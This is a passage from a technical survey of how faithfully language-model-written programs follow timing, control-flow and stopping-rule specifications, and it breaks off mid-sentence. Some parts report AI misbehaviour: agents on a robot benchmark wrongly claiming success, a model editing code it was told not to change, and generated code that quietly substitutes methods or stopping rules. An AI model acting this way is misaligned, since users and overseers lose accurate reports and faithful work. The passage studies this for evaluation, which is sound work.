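Each check returns one of three verdicts. It returns *violated* if there is any offending note, and *satisfied* if there is none and the trace is complete for the period in question. Otherwise it returns *unknown*, for example when a track is missing, the trace is truncated, or the checker has no clock evidence for the tempo. With only two verdicts, a checker could pass a program that has no kick drum at all, because it would find no kick off the grid.

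### How far to trust the checker

Timing errors in the checker would invalidate the measurement, so Ding tested the checker in several ways. A second implementation of Strudel's rules, which shares no code with the official one, ran 100,000 generated programs. The two implementations agreed on all 925,449 notes in the 99,999 programs that finished, and the remaining program exceeded its computing budget. The checker also gave the right verdict in all 500 cases with a known answer, 125 of which concerned time boundaries. Human reviewers agreed with its verdicts on 240 obligations in 96 programs written by models.

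In the most informative test, two reviewers carefully applied the written timing rules by hand to 50 cases and reached the expected answer in 45. They missed the other five because the rules were ambiguous, for example about whether a note counts as starting again when the scope cuts it in two. After Ding clarified the rules, reviewers in a second blind review agreed on all 50.

These tests are good evidence that the checker applies a contract correctly, but much weaker evidence that the contract matches what the user wanted. That depends on how someone translated the user's request into the contract.

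### How many of the music programs kept time

Ding gave 200 requests to four models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.6-terra, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model answered every request five times, for a total of 4,000 generations.

| Stage reached | Programs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The output has the required format | 3,674 | 91.85% |
| The program compiles | 3,241 | 81.03% |
| It gives complete traces for both required tracks | 2,561 | 64.03% |
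| It meets every obligation | 639 | 15.98% |

The checker confirmed that about one in five of the programs that compiled met every obligation. It could not certify another 680 because they gave no complete trace, and it found a definite violation in 1,909 programs with complete traces. The true share of faithful programs could therefore be higher than one in five, but it is at most 41%.

Three of the four kinds of obligation concern time, and the fourth concerns pitch. The totals combine all four, so the strict score of 15.98% reflects pitch as well as timing.

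The total combines two kinds of request, and the results for each were very different. Half were *controlled* requests, which Ding built from templates with a known contract and a reference program that satisfies it. Expert contributors wrote the other half in their own words, and two annotators translated these into contracts.

| | Controlled requests | Expert requests |
|---|---|---|
| Generations | 2,000 | 2,000 |
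| Complete traces | 1,591 | 970 |
| Complete traces with a violation | 940 (59.08%) | 969 (99.90%) |

At most one program for an expert request met every obligation, so nearly all of the 639 successes came from controlled requests. The success rate for controlled requests was about 32%, twice the overall rate.

The expert result is too extreme to accept as a measure of timing errors alone. One of the two reasons Ding gives for it is that expert requests contain more requirements. The 332 expert requests in the full collection average five each, and a strict score falls quickly as requirements accumulate.

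The other reason is that the evaluation required exact track names, while the output format allowed only a kick track and a bass track. In a related set of 142 failed programs for expert requests, every contract referred to a track outside those two, so no program could meet its contract, however accurate its timing. When Ding matched the names to the two permitted tracks where possible, 70 of the 142 programs ran and showed a genuine violation.

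Track names are only part of the explanation. For a later set of 192 requests, 30 new contributors confirmed both the contract and the role of each track. None of the 192 initial programs met every obligation: 77 broke the output format, 48 gave incomplete traces and 67 contained a violation. The controlled figure of about 32% is still the better estimate of how well these models follow a clear timing requirement, because its contracts and track names are the least open to dispute. Ding also tried showing the models the contract beforehand and giving them the checker's findings afterwards. These changes had opposite effects, which are described in the section on clearer specifications and better feedback.

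### Timers that advance once per scan

Musical time in Strudel is exact by construction, but timing on an industrial controller depends on how long its scans take, because it runs its program once per scan. Programmers measure time on these controllers with *timer blocks*. An on-delay timer, for example, switches its output on when its input has been on for a preset time. The block updates only when the program reaches it, usually once per scan, so a 45-millisecond timer on a controller with 10-millisecond scans switches after 50 milliseconds.

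Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC-PLC*, describe a tool that proves properties of ladder diagrams, a notation for controller programs that resembles a circuit of relays. If $E$ is the time a running timer has counted, $P$ its preset and $d$ the length of the current scan, the tool updates the timer by the rule

$$E' = \min(E + d,\; P) \quad \text{while } E < P.$$

By default, however, the tool counts scans rather than milliseconds, with $d = 1$ and the preset as a number of scans. This count measures time exactly if all scans have the same length. A pump run of 1,500 scans lasts 30 seconds when each scan takes 20 milliseconds, but 37.5 seconds when each takes 25. This would be the same mistake as using 300 iterations in the pump loop. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers at CERN verified the system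 that keeps people out of radiation areas at the GSI accelerator centre in Germany. Its simplified example of a monitoring function also counts controller cycles, and raises an error after two. Counting cycles makes a timer easier to analyse, but checking a requirement in seconds also requires knowing how long a cycle lasts.

People can also leave time out of a specification. In an example from Dantas and colleagues, a plausible first requirement for a stairwell light is that it may be on only when the motion sensor or a push button has switched it on. The tool refutes this because the light is still on one scan after the sensor's signal ends. A timer keeps it on for 20 seconds so that nobody has to climb the stairs in the dark. It is more useful to ask how long the light can stay on after the last movement.

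To prove a deadline, the tool lets the inputs take any values and each scan take any length within a stated range. A monitor adds up the time the trigger is on without a response. For a 50-millisecond timer with scans of 10 to 20 milliseconds, the proved bound is 69 milliseconds, because the scan in which the input switches on can contribute 20 milliseconds and the timer can then count 49 more without expiring. The researchers used an exhaustive search to find the longest possible response time for each of 26 generated programs. In every case the tool confirmed that time as a bound and refuted a bound one millisecond shorter.

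The proof assumes that all the timers in one scan read the same clock value and that every scan lasts a whole number of milliseconds within the stated range. Dantas and colleagues tested what happens when these assumptions fail by running timer code from MATIEC, an open-source compiler for controller programs, with an artificial clock that broke one assumption at a time.

| Program | Broken assumption | Proved bound | Response with the assumption broken |
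|---|---|---|---|
| A 30 ms timer that starts a 40 ms timer, with 10 ms scans | Each timer reads the clock separately | 70 ms | 90 ms |
| A 50 ms timer, with 10 ms scans | One scan takes 40 ms | 50 ms | 80 ms |
| A 50 ms timer, with scans of 10 to 20 ms | Scan lengths include fractions of a millisecond | 69 ms | 69.9 ms |

In the first case, each timer starts counting late in one scan and reads the clock early in a later one, so each needs an extra scan. In the second, the slow scan lasts 30 milliseconds longer than it should and delays the response by the same amount. When the assumptions were restored, the same code stayed within the proved bounds.

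Whether the assumptions hold depends on the software that runs the program. Beremiz, an open-source system, reads the computer's clock once per cycle, so its timers follow real time, but a slow cycle can put the timing outside the stated range. OpenPLC, also open-source, instead keeps its own count, adding the configured scan length after each scan regardless of how long the scan took. If the configured length is 10 milliseconds and the scans take 12, a 30-second pump run lasts 36 seconds, while the timer shows exactly 30.

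The experiment by Dantas and colleagues shows that a correct program and a correct proof are not enough to guarantee that a deadline is met in real time. Someone also has to measure the scan length, which a language model cannot determine from the source code alone. The study does not measure how often language models get timers wrong, and Dantas and colleagues present the link between their timing results and the code that MATIEC produces as evidence rather than proof.

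### Whether tests of microcontroller code check timing

Small devices such as thermostats and toys use microcontrollers, which often run a single program written for one job. *EmbedAgent* (Xu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces EmbedBench, a benchmark for such programs. It has 126 problems with components such as lights, buttons, displays and small motors. The generated code runs in Wokwi, a browser-based circuit simulator, and each problem has three to five tests.

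The tests inspect the simulated components rather than the program's printed output. In one problem, a display must start at 0 and add 3 at every press of a button, showing only the last digit. The tests check the display after one, two, three and twenty presses. This covers states during the run as well as at the end, but does not establish when the display changed. Because the test program communicates with the simulator over a network, every state it inspects must last at least 2 seconds. The tests could detect a pump that runs for 10 seconds instead of 30, but they cannot reliably distinguish readings every 2 seconds from readings every 2.3 seconds.

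DeepSeek-R1 had the best result on the main programming task, 55.6%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the score is a poor guide to current ones. Some of the failures involved the timing of button presses. The metal contacts in a button bounce, which can make one press look like several, so programs have to *debounce* the signal. A typical generated solution accepted a press if at least 150 milliseconds had passed since the last accepted one, so holding the button down slightly longer than that counted as two presses. The code should instead look for a change from released to pressed and start its timer there. On problems with buttons, faulty debouncing caused 43 of 108 errors when the model received a circuit diagram, and 51 of 106 when it also had to design the circuit.

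Tests of finer timing have to use the same clock as the program. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EmbedGym*, criticise EmbedBench's 2-second rule for ruling out tests of sampling intervals and of communication between chips, which can depend on milliseconds. Their environment emulates the processor instruction by instruction and times the test by the emulated processor's clock, so a slow host computer makes the test take longer without changing its result. When the emulated clock reaches the time for a test step, the environment pauses the processor, changes an input or checks a state, and then continues.

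Timing with a shared clock also requires a common starting point. One of the processors takes 4 microseconds to get from power-on to the first line of the user's program, and another takes 402 to 502 milliseconds. A test that counted from power-on could press a button before the program had begun. Zhao and colleagues therefore count from the start of the user's program, which reduces the difference between processors to less than 20 microseconds.

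Coding agents based on eight models, several of them from 2026, attempted 598 tasks. When the agents had only the compiler to help them, 99.7% of their programs compiled, but 19.9% of those that compiled failed the hidden timed tests. The failure rate ranged from 6.7% to 39.0% across models. As with the music programs, the failures include faults unrelated to timing, such as reversed pins and wrong formulas for converting sensor signals, so 19.9% is an upper limit on the share that failed because of timing.

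Timed tests can be too strict or too lenient. While building the benchmark, Zhao and colleagues used an automated review that relaxed some overly strict timing windows and tightened other checks that a program could pass with stale or fixed output. Tests that check only at chosen moments can also miss failures between them. For example, a test that checks the pump 1 second and 29 seconds after it starts would miss a brief shutoff in between. Confirming 30 seconds of continuous pumping requires recording every change of state.

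## Control-flow constraints: order, branches and remembered state

Control-flow constraints specify which steps happen, in what order and under which conditions. A controller can violate them even when its timing is perfect, for example by starting the pump under the wrong conditions. The table gives five common kinds, with examples from the pump and from a communication protocol. In the protocol, a sender transmits numbered packets over an unreliable channel and a receiver confirms each one. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Driven Generation and Evaluation of Discrete-Event World Models via the DEVS Formalism*, gave language models a written description of this protocol and had them program it.

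| Kind | What the specification fixes | Pump | Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | One step comes before another. | Finish the pump run before taking the next reading. | Wait for the current packet's confirmation before sending the next packet. |
| Condition | A step happens only if something is true. | Start the pump only if the readings are below 20%. | Accept a confirmation only if its control bit matches the packet's. |
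| Exception | An unusual event calls for a different step. | If the ten minutes end during a pump run, let the run finish. | If no valid confirmation arrives within 20 milliseconds, send the same packet again. |
| Repetition | A step recurs for each item, or until something happens. | Keep taking readings while the pump is off. | Repeat for as many packets as the user requested. |
| Remembered state | A step depends on earlier events. | Count only low readings that are consecutive. | Alternate the control bit between 0 and 1 from one packet to the next. |

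One clause can combine several kinds of constraint. "If two consecutive readings are below 20%" is a condition, but the program must remember the previous reading to evaluate it.

### The readings 19, 25 and 18

Let $r_i$ be the $i$-th reading and $c_i$ the number of low readings in a row up to that point. Between pump runs, the faithful controller computes

$$c_i = \begin{cases} c_{i-1} + 1 & \text{if } r_i < 20 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

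and starts the pump when $c_i$ reaches 2. The controller with the counting fault described earlier replaces the 0 with $c_{i-1}$, so a high reading leaves the count as it was.

| Time | Reading | Count with reset | Count without reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 19% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 s | 25% | 0 | 1 |
| 4 s | 18% | 1 | 2, so the pump starts |

The faithful controller leaves the pump off, because the two low readings are not consecutive. If the readings are 19 and 18, both counts reach 2 at the second reading and both controllers start the pump. Both therefore pass a test with two low readings in a row. Of the eight possible patterns of low and high in three readings, only low, high, low makes the two controllers behave differently.

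A program can also forget too much. This loop takes its readings in pairs:

```python
first = sensor.read()
clock.sleep(2)
second = sensor.read()
if first < 20 and second < 20:
    run_pump()
clock.sleep(2)
```

It passes the same test and correctly ignores the low readings in 19, 25, 18. But given the readings 25, 19, 18 and 25, it compares 25 with 19 and then 18 with 25, so it misses the consecutive low readings 19 and 18.

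One test can catch both faults. If the readings are 19, 25, 25, 18, 17 and then stay at 25 or above, the faithful controller starts the pump at 8 seconds. The controller that never resets its count starts it at 6 seconds, and the one that reads in pairs doesn't start it at all. The tester has to record when the pump starts, because the controller that never resets its count would also pass a check that the pump ran once.

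### Simulators written from a description

Chen, Zhuang and colleagues measured this kind of fidelity on larger programs. They asked language models to write simulators of systems that change only when an event occurs, such as a bank or a railway line. An agent could test a plan in such a simulator before acting on it, but only if the simulated events follow the rules of the real system.

The DEVS-Gen method takes its name from the Discrete Event System Specification, an established way of dividing a simulator into components. Each component has its own state and timing rules and communicates with the others only by messages. The language model first plans the components and the messages between them, then writes each component separately. Finally, it writes the code that connects them, using summaries of the components as written. It never runs the program during this process.

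The benchmark has seven scenarios, adapted from simulators that human experts published. The written descriptions run from 507 to 966 words, and the reference programs from 570 to 1,476 lines.

| Scenario | A control-flow requirement in it |
|---|---|
| Epidemic | Move people between five groups each day without changing the total population. |
| Packet protocol | Send the next packet only after a valid confirmation. |
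| Barbershop | Turn customers away when eight are already waiting. |
| Online bank | Drop a payment request at the first failed check, and change the balance only at the end. |
| Light rail | Let passengers board and leave one at a time. |
| File transfer | Pause and resume downloads on command while uploads continue. |
| Military airlift | Discard cargo that has waited too long, even if nothing else is happening. |

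The packet protocol shows why the evaluators examined traces rather than final results. Each of its two channels keeps a noise level $x$, which starts at 42 by default and changes with every packet:

$$x_{\text{new}} = (17\,x_{\text{old}} + 11) \bmod 100.$$

The channel drops the packet if the new value is below 10. The first four values are 25, 36, 23 and 2, so it drops the fourth packet. The sender tries again and the packet arrives, but the return channel, which follows the same formula, drops the confirmation. The sender receives confirmation of the fourth packet only after the third attempt. A program that mistakenly resets $x$ to 42 before every packet would get 25 each time and never drop anything. Every packet eventually arrives in both cases, so checking only what the receiver gets would miss the fault.

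For each test run $i$, the evaluators set $v_i = 1$ if the simulator finished without an error or a timeout and wrote its trace in the required format, and $v_i = 0$ otherwise. The *operational score* is the average of $v_i$. They then checked the trace against two sets of rules. One set concerns individual components, such as how long a customer's haircut takes, and the other concerns interactions, such as whether an effect appears before its cause. If the run meets $m$ of $M$ component rules and $k$ of $K$ interaction rules, it receives

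$$c_i = \frac{v_i}{2}\left(\frac{m}{M} + \frac{k}{K}\right),$$

and the *behavioural score* is the average of $c_i$. The two sets count equally, whatever their sizes. A run that meets 9 of 10 component rules and 1 of 2 interaction rules receives 0.70, although it meets 83% of all the rules.

This is a measure of partial adherence, so the share of simulators that met every rule could be far lower than the score.

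### Running well and behaving well

A run with $v_i = 0$ also scores zero for behaviour, so both crashes and broken rules lower the behavioural score. Dividing this score by the operational score gives the average behavioural score for the runs that produced a valid trace. The table shows the results for DEVS-Gen with four models, and the last column gives this quotient.

| Model | Operational score | Behavioural score | Behaviour in valid runs |
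|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Llama 4 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Llama 4, an open model from Meta, had the best operational score because all its simulators ran and produced well-formed traces. It also had the worst behavioural score, because those traces met less than a third of the rules on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 produced more simulators that failed, but the ones that ran nearly always did what the description required. Choosing between the two models by how often their programs ran would therefore favour the one that followed the description less closely.

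GPT-5.2's scores leave little room for violations in valid runs, at least of the rules the evaluators checked. The evaluators wrote unusually strict descriptions because they wanted to measure programming rather than the ability to guess what a user means. Even so, the protocol's description is unclear about whether the sender must repeat its 10-millisecond preparation delay before resending a packet. A checker that enforced either reading could reject a faithful simulator.

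Planning the components first helped, but nearly all the gain came from getting more simulators to run, and fidelity may not have improved. When GLM-4.7 wrote each simulator as a single free-form script, it scored 0.74 for operation and 0.57 for behaviour. With DEVS-Gen, it scored 0.95 and 0.74. In valid runs, however, its average behaviour score was 0.77 with the script and 0.78 with DEVS-Gen. For Qwen3-30B, that average rose only from 0.69 to 0.72.

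Chen, Zhuang and colleagues also tested two coding agents, OpenHands and SWE-agent, that could run their programs and fix errors. They report that the agents' success rate levelled off below 80% however long they ran, because they kept repeating superficial repairs. That finding combines results from all four models. With GLM-4.7, OpenHands produced a valid trace every time and scored 0.91 for behaviour, compared with 0.75 for DEVS-Gen. With Llama 4, OpenHands scored only 0.12. Most of the operational scores are close to multiples of 1/21, which suggests about three attempts at each scenario, so small differences between methods mean little.

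### How the simulators went wrong

The researchers inspected the failures by hand and described the main kinds, but did not count them. One recurrent fault in DEVS-Gen's programs involved the order of output and state change. Under the DEVS rules, when a component's waiting time ends, it must send the output for its current state before moving to the next state. Code from weaker models sometimes computed the output at the wrong point in this cycle, so it did not match the state.

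A simplified sender shows the effect. Suppose `packet` starts at 1.

```python
send(packet)       # output from the current state
packet += 1        # then the change of state
```

With the lines swapped, the sender transmits packets 2, 3 and 4 but never packet 1. Both lines are present and each is correct by itself. The shift register described earlier failed similarly because the program overwrote each bit before copying it to its neighbour.

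Other simulators had a sound overall design but missed an edge case in the description. Such cases are easy to overlook because they matter only in particular circumstances. For example, the protocol requires a busy receiver to store one arriving packet and ignore any others until it is free. With the default delays, a sender that waits for each confirmation never sends packets fast enough to reach a busy receiver. A tester would have to shorten the timeout to check whether the program implements this rule.

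The programs that ran without crashing but produced empty or meaningless traces came instead from restricted versions of the two coding agents, which could not run the code they wrote. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues attribute these failures to a poor grasp of the main event loop, the part of a simulator that advances the clock and delivers events. For example, a program can define a barber, a queue and a list of customers, but exit normally without ever starting the loop.

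A checker that looked only for forbidden events would accept both the resulting empty trace and a music program with no kick drum. The section on how evaluators detect unfaithful code covers trace checking more generally.

### Right outputs by another route

Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts a list by merge sort, a method that splits the list, sorts the halves and merges them. The model returns one that calls the language's built-in sorting function. The program sorts the list correctly, but whether it is faithful to the request depends on whether the user required merge sort or mentioned it only to describe the result.

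There is a good case for accepting the program, because under the definition of fidelity as inclusion of behaviours, steps that no outside observer can see do not matter. Compilers rely on the same freedom when they reorder or remove instructions without changing a program's visible behaviour. People also often describe a method because that is the easiest way to explain what they want. Someone who writes "go through the readings one by one and add them up" would rarely object to a built-in `sum`. Requiring the literal procedure would rule out simpler and faster code for no benefit.

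One argument against substituting another method is that "right outputs" usually means right outputs on the inputs someone tested. A known method can be a reason to trust the program on all the others, and substituting a different one removes that reason. Hard-coded answers, discussed in the section on silent simplification, are the extreme example. The user may also have unstated reasons for specifying a method. A colleague may have to maintain the code, a regulator may have approved one procedure, or the user may be a student learning merge sort. The model can always propose another method openly instead of substituting it.

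The second argument is stronger when the specification requires the method. "By merge sort" is then an obligation, like the `for` loop in the Fibonacci request, even though a trace would not reveal a violation. If the method is only an illustration, the code may use a different one. Plain language often doesn't make clear which is meant, so an evaluator who penalises every departure from a described method will penalise some faithful code.

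A specification can require a particular route in several ways, and each needs a different check. Some required steps appear as events in the trace. Suppose the pump's specification had a fifth sentence, "Record each reading in the log before acting on it." A controller that wrote to the log after each pump run would pump at the same times and finish with the same entries. But if the power failed during a run, the log would lack the reading that had started the pump, which an auditor would need. A time-stamped trace would show that the controller logged readings after pump runs instead of before them.

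Security controls raise the same issue, because a program without an access check works normally until someone abuses it. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) argues that finding no weakness in generated code does not show that it meets its security requirements, and proposes tracing each requirement to the code that implements it. In one test, 27 of 28 generated files cited requirements by their identifiers. For 15 identifiers that each correspond to a single control, 192 of 202 citations were in files that contained the control. Reviewers can use such citations to decide where to look, though the presence of a control doesn't prove that it works.

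Other required techniques appear only in the source code. *SimdBench* (2025) tests whether models can use SIMD intrinsics, commands that make a processor apply one operation to several numbers at once. Ordinary code can give the same answers by processing one number at a time. To detect such code, *SimdBench* first compiles each program without the files that intrinsics need, and a program that still compiles doesn't use them. A program passes only if it contains intrinsics, runs and agrees with a reference solution.

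A proof that a program's output is correct need not show how the program obtained it, so *AlgoVeri*, the benchmark of formally verified algorithms, also applies a final check for "cheating and algorithmic degeneration".

A limit on how quickly running time may grow with input size restricts the choice of algorithm without prescribing one. *AlgoBench* (2026) changes known programming problems so that the familiar solution no longer suffices. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 passed the tests on 72.7% of the problems, and on 59.1% when solutions also had to meet the running-time target. Those percentages correspond to 16 and 13 problems out of 22, so the sample may be very small. A slow solution violates the specification only if the specification limits running time.

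The variety of valid routes makes it hard to evaluate programs by comparing their structure. *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the engineering company ABB, describes a system that turns written plant requirements into control diagrams. One requirement allows acid to flow into a reactor only when the reactor is between 20% and 90% full. Using OpenAI's GPT-5, the system correctly made 98.6% of the connections for the main control strategies in 65 test cases.

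That figure excludes "glue logic", Koziolek and colleagues' term for the Boolean expressions, timers and arithmetic that join the main blocks. They did not compare this logic with their reference diagrams because engineers can arrange it correctly in many ways. But conditions such as the acid rule often depend on it, and they note that the model sometimes omitted permitted ranges that were hard to express with their limited library of blocks. The 98.6% is therefore weak evidence that the generated controllers obey their conditions. Running the diagrams and checking when the acid flows would test the rule without favouring one arrangement.

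### Scoring the method apart from the result

Two benchmarks are designed to measure whether code follows a prescribed method, separately from whether it is correct. *Pseudo2CodeQA* (Rahman, Koana and Danish, 2026) prescribes the method in pseudocode, an informal outline of a program's steps. Each of its 300 Python tasks has a description, pseudocode, a reference program and tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 graded the generated programs from 1 to 5 on six criteria, including correctness and adherence to the pseudocode.

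Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest among models that wrote the code directly, with 4.33 for correctness and 4.29 for adherence. The researchers also built a pipeline in which Gemini first writes pseudocode, then the program, and then tests for it, which scored 4.75 for correctness and 4.80 for adherence. However, Gemini had also produced the benchmark's pseudocode and reference programs, so its solutions may match them more closely than another model's would.

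The two scores differ by at most 0.06 for every system in the comparison. Perhaps the programs that follow the pseudocode are also the correct ones. Or the judge may have based both scores on one overall assessment, especially since it had access to the reference program and the test results while grading. A benchmark meant to separate method from result needs programs that get only one of them right, such as a correct program that deliberately ignores the pseudocode.

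People graded 100 of the tasks, and their scores raise the same doubt. On the hard tasks, the programs passed 71% of the tests, yet the average grades were 4.70 for adherence and 4.69 for correctness. Rahman and colleagues take the high grades as a sign that the programs preserved the intended reasoning even when they failed. That could explain the adherence grade, but it doesn't seem to explain why programs that failed so many tests got almost full marks for correctness. Two people each graded a different half of the tasks, so we can't tell whether they would have agreed.

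*IFEvalCode* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of a lenient judge by using two test programs for every task. One tests whether the generated code gives the right results, and the other checks whether it follows the instructions. The benchmark has 810 tasks in eight programming languages, each with an English and a Chinese version. The instructions include bans on recursion and limits on running time, as well as rules about names, comments and the number of lines.

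On the English tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave correct results in 36.8% of cases and followed the instructions in 23.0%. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest correctness score, 43.1%, but followed the instructions in only 18.8%. The DeepSeek figures may be unreliable because the published English and Chinese results are identical in all eight programming languages, which looks like a copying error. On the Chinese tasks, GPT-4.1 showed a similar gap, with 36.4% correct and 24.7% following the instructions.

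A score for correctness can't replace a score for following instructions, or the reverse. In C++, GPT-4.1 solved 27% of the tasks and followed the instructions in 6%. In shell scripts, it solved 40% and followed the instructions in 52%, so some programs followed the instructions but still gave wrong results.

The low absolute figures are weaker evidence of how often models ignore a prescribed method. The annotators removed questions that half of a group of models could already answer, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. A program also fails the instruction check if it uses the right algorithm but breaks a naming rule. Yang and colleagues identify style, naming and performance limits as the hardest kinds of instruction, so much of the shortfall may be unrelated to control flow.

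## Stopping rules: when a process must end

A stopping rule specifies when a process ends and what happens to any work in progress. Two of the four sentences in the pump's specification do this. They require the controller to stop after three pump runs or ten minutes, whichever comes first, and to let a run in progress finish. A program can take every reading on time and start the pump under the right conditions but still stop too early, too late or not at all.

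### What a complete rule contains

| Kind | The process ends when | For the pump | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed count | a step has happened a set number of times | Stop after three pump runs. | Show a participant 40 pictures. |
| Time limit | a set time has passed | Stop after ten minutes. | Sell a share after 30 days. |
| Convergence threshold | a quantity has almost stopped changing | Stop when the level changes by less than 1 point between readings. | Train a network until its error levels off. |
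| External signal | something outside the process calls for it | Stop when an operator presses a button. | Halt a clinical trial when its safety board says so. |
| Combination | any or all of several conditions hold | Stop after three runs or ten minutes, whichever comes first. | Train until the error levels off, for at most 1,000 rounds. |

A stopping condition is rarely enough by itself. A complete rule also specifies when the program checks the condition, how multiple conditions combine, and what happens to unfinished work.

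Mistakes in combining stopping conditions can be expensive. *Forecast-to-Fill* (2025) describes a strategy for trading gold futures that sells when any one of three conditions is met: the price has fallen a certain amount below the purchase price, it has fallen a somewhat smaller amount from its peak, or 30 trading days have passed. A program that waited for all three would hold the investment for at least 30 trading days, even if the price collapsed.

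The moment of checking matters when a condition can become true and then false again. A program that compares a price with its limit only at the close of trading misses a fall that has reversed by then. Convergence thresholds have a related problem, because a quantity can stand still briefly and then move again. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, studied a rule that allows for this. One language model drafts an answer, another criticises it, and the first revises. If $d_t$ is the difference in meaning between draft $t$ and the draft before it, on a scale from 0 to 2, the loop ends when

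$$d_{t-1} < 0.06 \quad \text{and} \quad d_t < 0.06.$$

In one example, the differences for drafts 2, 3 and 4 were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, so the loop ended at draft 4. Code that stopped at the first small difference would have returned draft 3.

An earlier version of Shrivastava's software contained the stopping logic twice, once to end the loop and once to report why it had ended. The two copies checked the conditions in different orders, so the reported reason could differ from the one that ended the loop. When any one condition is enough to stop, the order doesn't affect when the loop ends, but it does determine which condition is given as the reason if two hold at once. Shrivastava replaced both copies with one shared function.

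The pump must finish a run in progress, but other processes abandon unfinished work or settle it immediately. *BacktestBench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which models test trading strategies on past prices, requires the program to sell any shares it still holds when the test period ends. If the program buys a share at 100 and the price is 120 at the end, the forced sale brings a profit of 20. Code that counts only the strategy's own sales would report a profit of zero, which also looks like an ordinary result.

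### Three faults in the pump's stopping rule

The specification joins its two limits with "or", and a programmer might copy the word into the loop:

```python
while runs < 3 or clock.now() < end:
    runs += step()   # one reading, any pump run due, then the wait
```

But "or" belongs to the condition for stopping, and a `while` loop needs the condition for continuing. If $A$ means that three runs are complete and $B$ that ten minutes have passed, the program should continue while

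$$\neg(A \lor B) = \neg A \land \neg B,$$

so the loop needs `and`. With `or`, it stops only when both limits have been reached. If the tank stays low, the controller runs the pump 19 times instead of three and ends at 608 seconds. If the tank stays full, the third run never comes and the controller never stops. The two hurried tests described earlier, with the tank held at 50% and at 10%, would both expose this fault.

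The `range(300)` loop from the section on timing is easy to miss because it counts readings instead of checking the ten-minute limit. With the slow sensor, the loop takes 690 seconds, and two 30-second pump runs bring the total to 750. The controller therefore runs two and a half minutes too long and may start a third pump run in that time.

The ten-minute limit can also come from outside the program. Suppose an operator launches the controller with a command that kills it after 600 seconds. If the pump starts at 590 seconds and switches off when the controller stops, it runs for 10 seconds instead of 30. If it doesn't switch off, it keeps running, because the program never reaches `pump.off()`. A reviewer who read only the Python function would miss this problem.

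### Halting and stopping at the right point

A standard way to prove that a loop ends is to find a *ranking function*, a whole number computed from the program's variables that falls with every pass and never goes below zero while the loop continues. *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (2026) has a language model propose such functions and a verifier check them. In its small example, a loop subtracts 1 from $x$ and adds 1 to $y$ while $x > 0$, so $x$ itself is a ranking function. In the experiments, the model sometimes changed the code despite an instruction not to, and a proof about the changed code might not apply to the original, so the method also checks that the rest of the program is unchanged.

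The number of passes left is a ranking function for the pump's loop of 300 readings, so the loop provably ends if each pass does. It can still end 150 seconds late. The loop with `or` runs forever when the tank stays full, so it has no ranking function, and someone trying to prove that it halts would discover the fault. Proving termination therefore catches a broken stopping rule only if the rule might let the program run forever.

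A hard cap on the number of passes gives the same guarantee with less effort. Shrivastava proves that the drafting loop ends within its maximum of six rounds, whatever the drafts contain, because no setting can switch off the final check. Used alone, however, a cap does not depend on whether the answer is still improving, and Shrivastava argues that it wastes rounds on easy questions and cuts off hard ones.

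The experiment supports the first half of that argument better than the second. On 60 questions given to a small 8-billion-parameter model, the convergence rule stopped after 3.92 rounds on average and used 38% less text than the full six rounds. Quality fell by only 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the scores were too noisy to rule out a slightly larger loss. But stopping after one round did at least as well as running all six, so there is little sign that the cap cut off answers that needed more work.

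Caps can also hide a stopping rule that has no effect. In one variant, the loop was supposed to end as soon as the critic approved a draft, with a cap of six rounds. Every run went to six rounds. The critic may never have approved a draft, or it may have approved one in words that the code didn't match, since the code looked only for feedback beginning with "APPROVED". Either way, each run ended normally and the source code contained the rule.

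Recording which condition ended each run makes such problems visible. *An LLM-Orchestrated Agent for Directional-Coupler Design with Self-Consistent Eigenmode and FDTD Validation* (Biswas, De and Islam, 2026) describes a program that designs an optical component and can stop in four ways. The design can converge, the search can reach its maximum number of steps, a guard can detect that the search is oscillating or overshooting, or the language model can end the search rather than try again. Of the two runs listed, one reached the maximum after ten steps, and the model ended the other after four. Both returned a usable design, but neither had converged. Ordinary code checks for convergence, so the model can end the search but cannot certify its result.

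*CodeActionBench* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents control simulated robots, also records why an attempt ended separately from whether the agent completed the task. Claude Opus 5 ended 54 of its 75 attempts by declaring itself finished, and it wrongly claimed success in 11 of those 54. The other 21 attempts ended when it reached a limit. GPT-6 Astra ended 72 attempts by declaring itself finished, and it wrongly claimed success in three of them. These results measure how well an agent judges its own work, not the stopping rules in programs it writes for other people.

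A hard cap can coexist with the requested rule if it comes late enough. If the sensor responds instantly, the pump controller takes its last possible reading at 598 seconds, and a pump run triggered by that reading ends at 628 seconds. A cap at eleven minutes (660 seconds) would therefore stop a stuck controller without interrupting one that follows the rule.

### Five tests instead of one

A changed stopping rule can spoil a statistical result without leaving any sign in the output. Suppose a researcher asks a language model for a program that collects five equal batches of data on a drug and then tests once, at the 5% level, whether the drug has an effect. If the drug has no effect, this test will still report one 5% of the time, which is called a false positive. The model instead writes a program that tests after every batch and stops at the first significant result. This may look like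 a sensible way to collect less data, since the program uses the requested test and threshold.

Let $x_i$ be the result of batch $i$, scaled so that it follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 if the drug does nothing. After $k$ batches the test computes

$$Z_k = \frac{x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_k}{\sqrt{k}}$$

and reports an effect if $|Z_k| > 1.96$. Each test taken alone has a 5% chance of a false positive. But the program reports an effect if any of the five tests does, and

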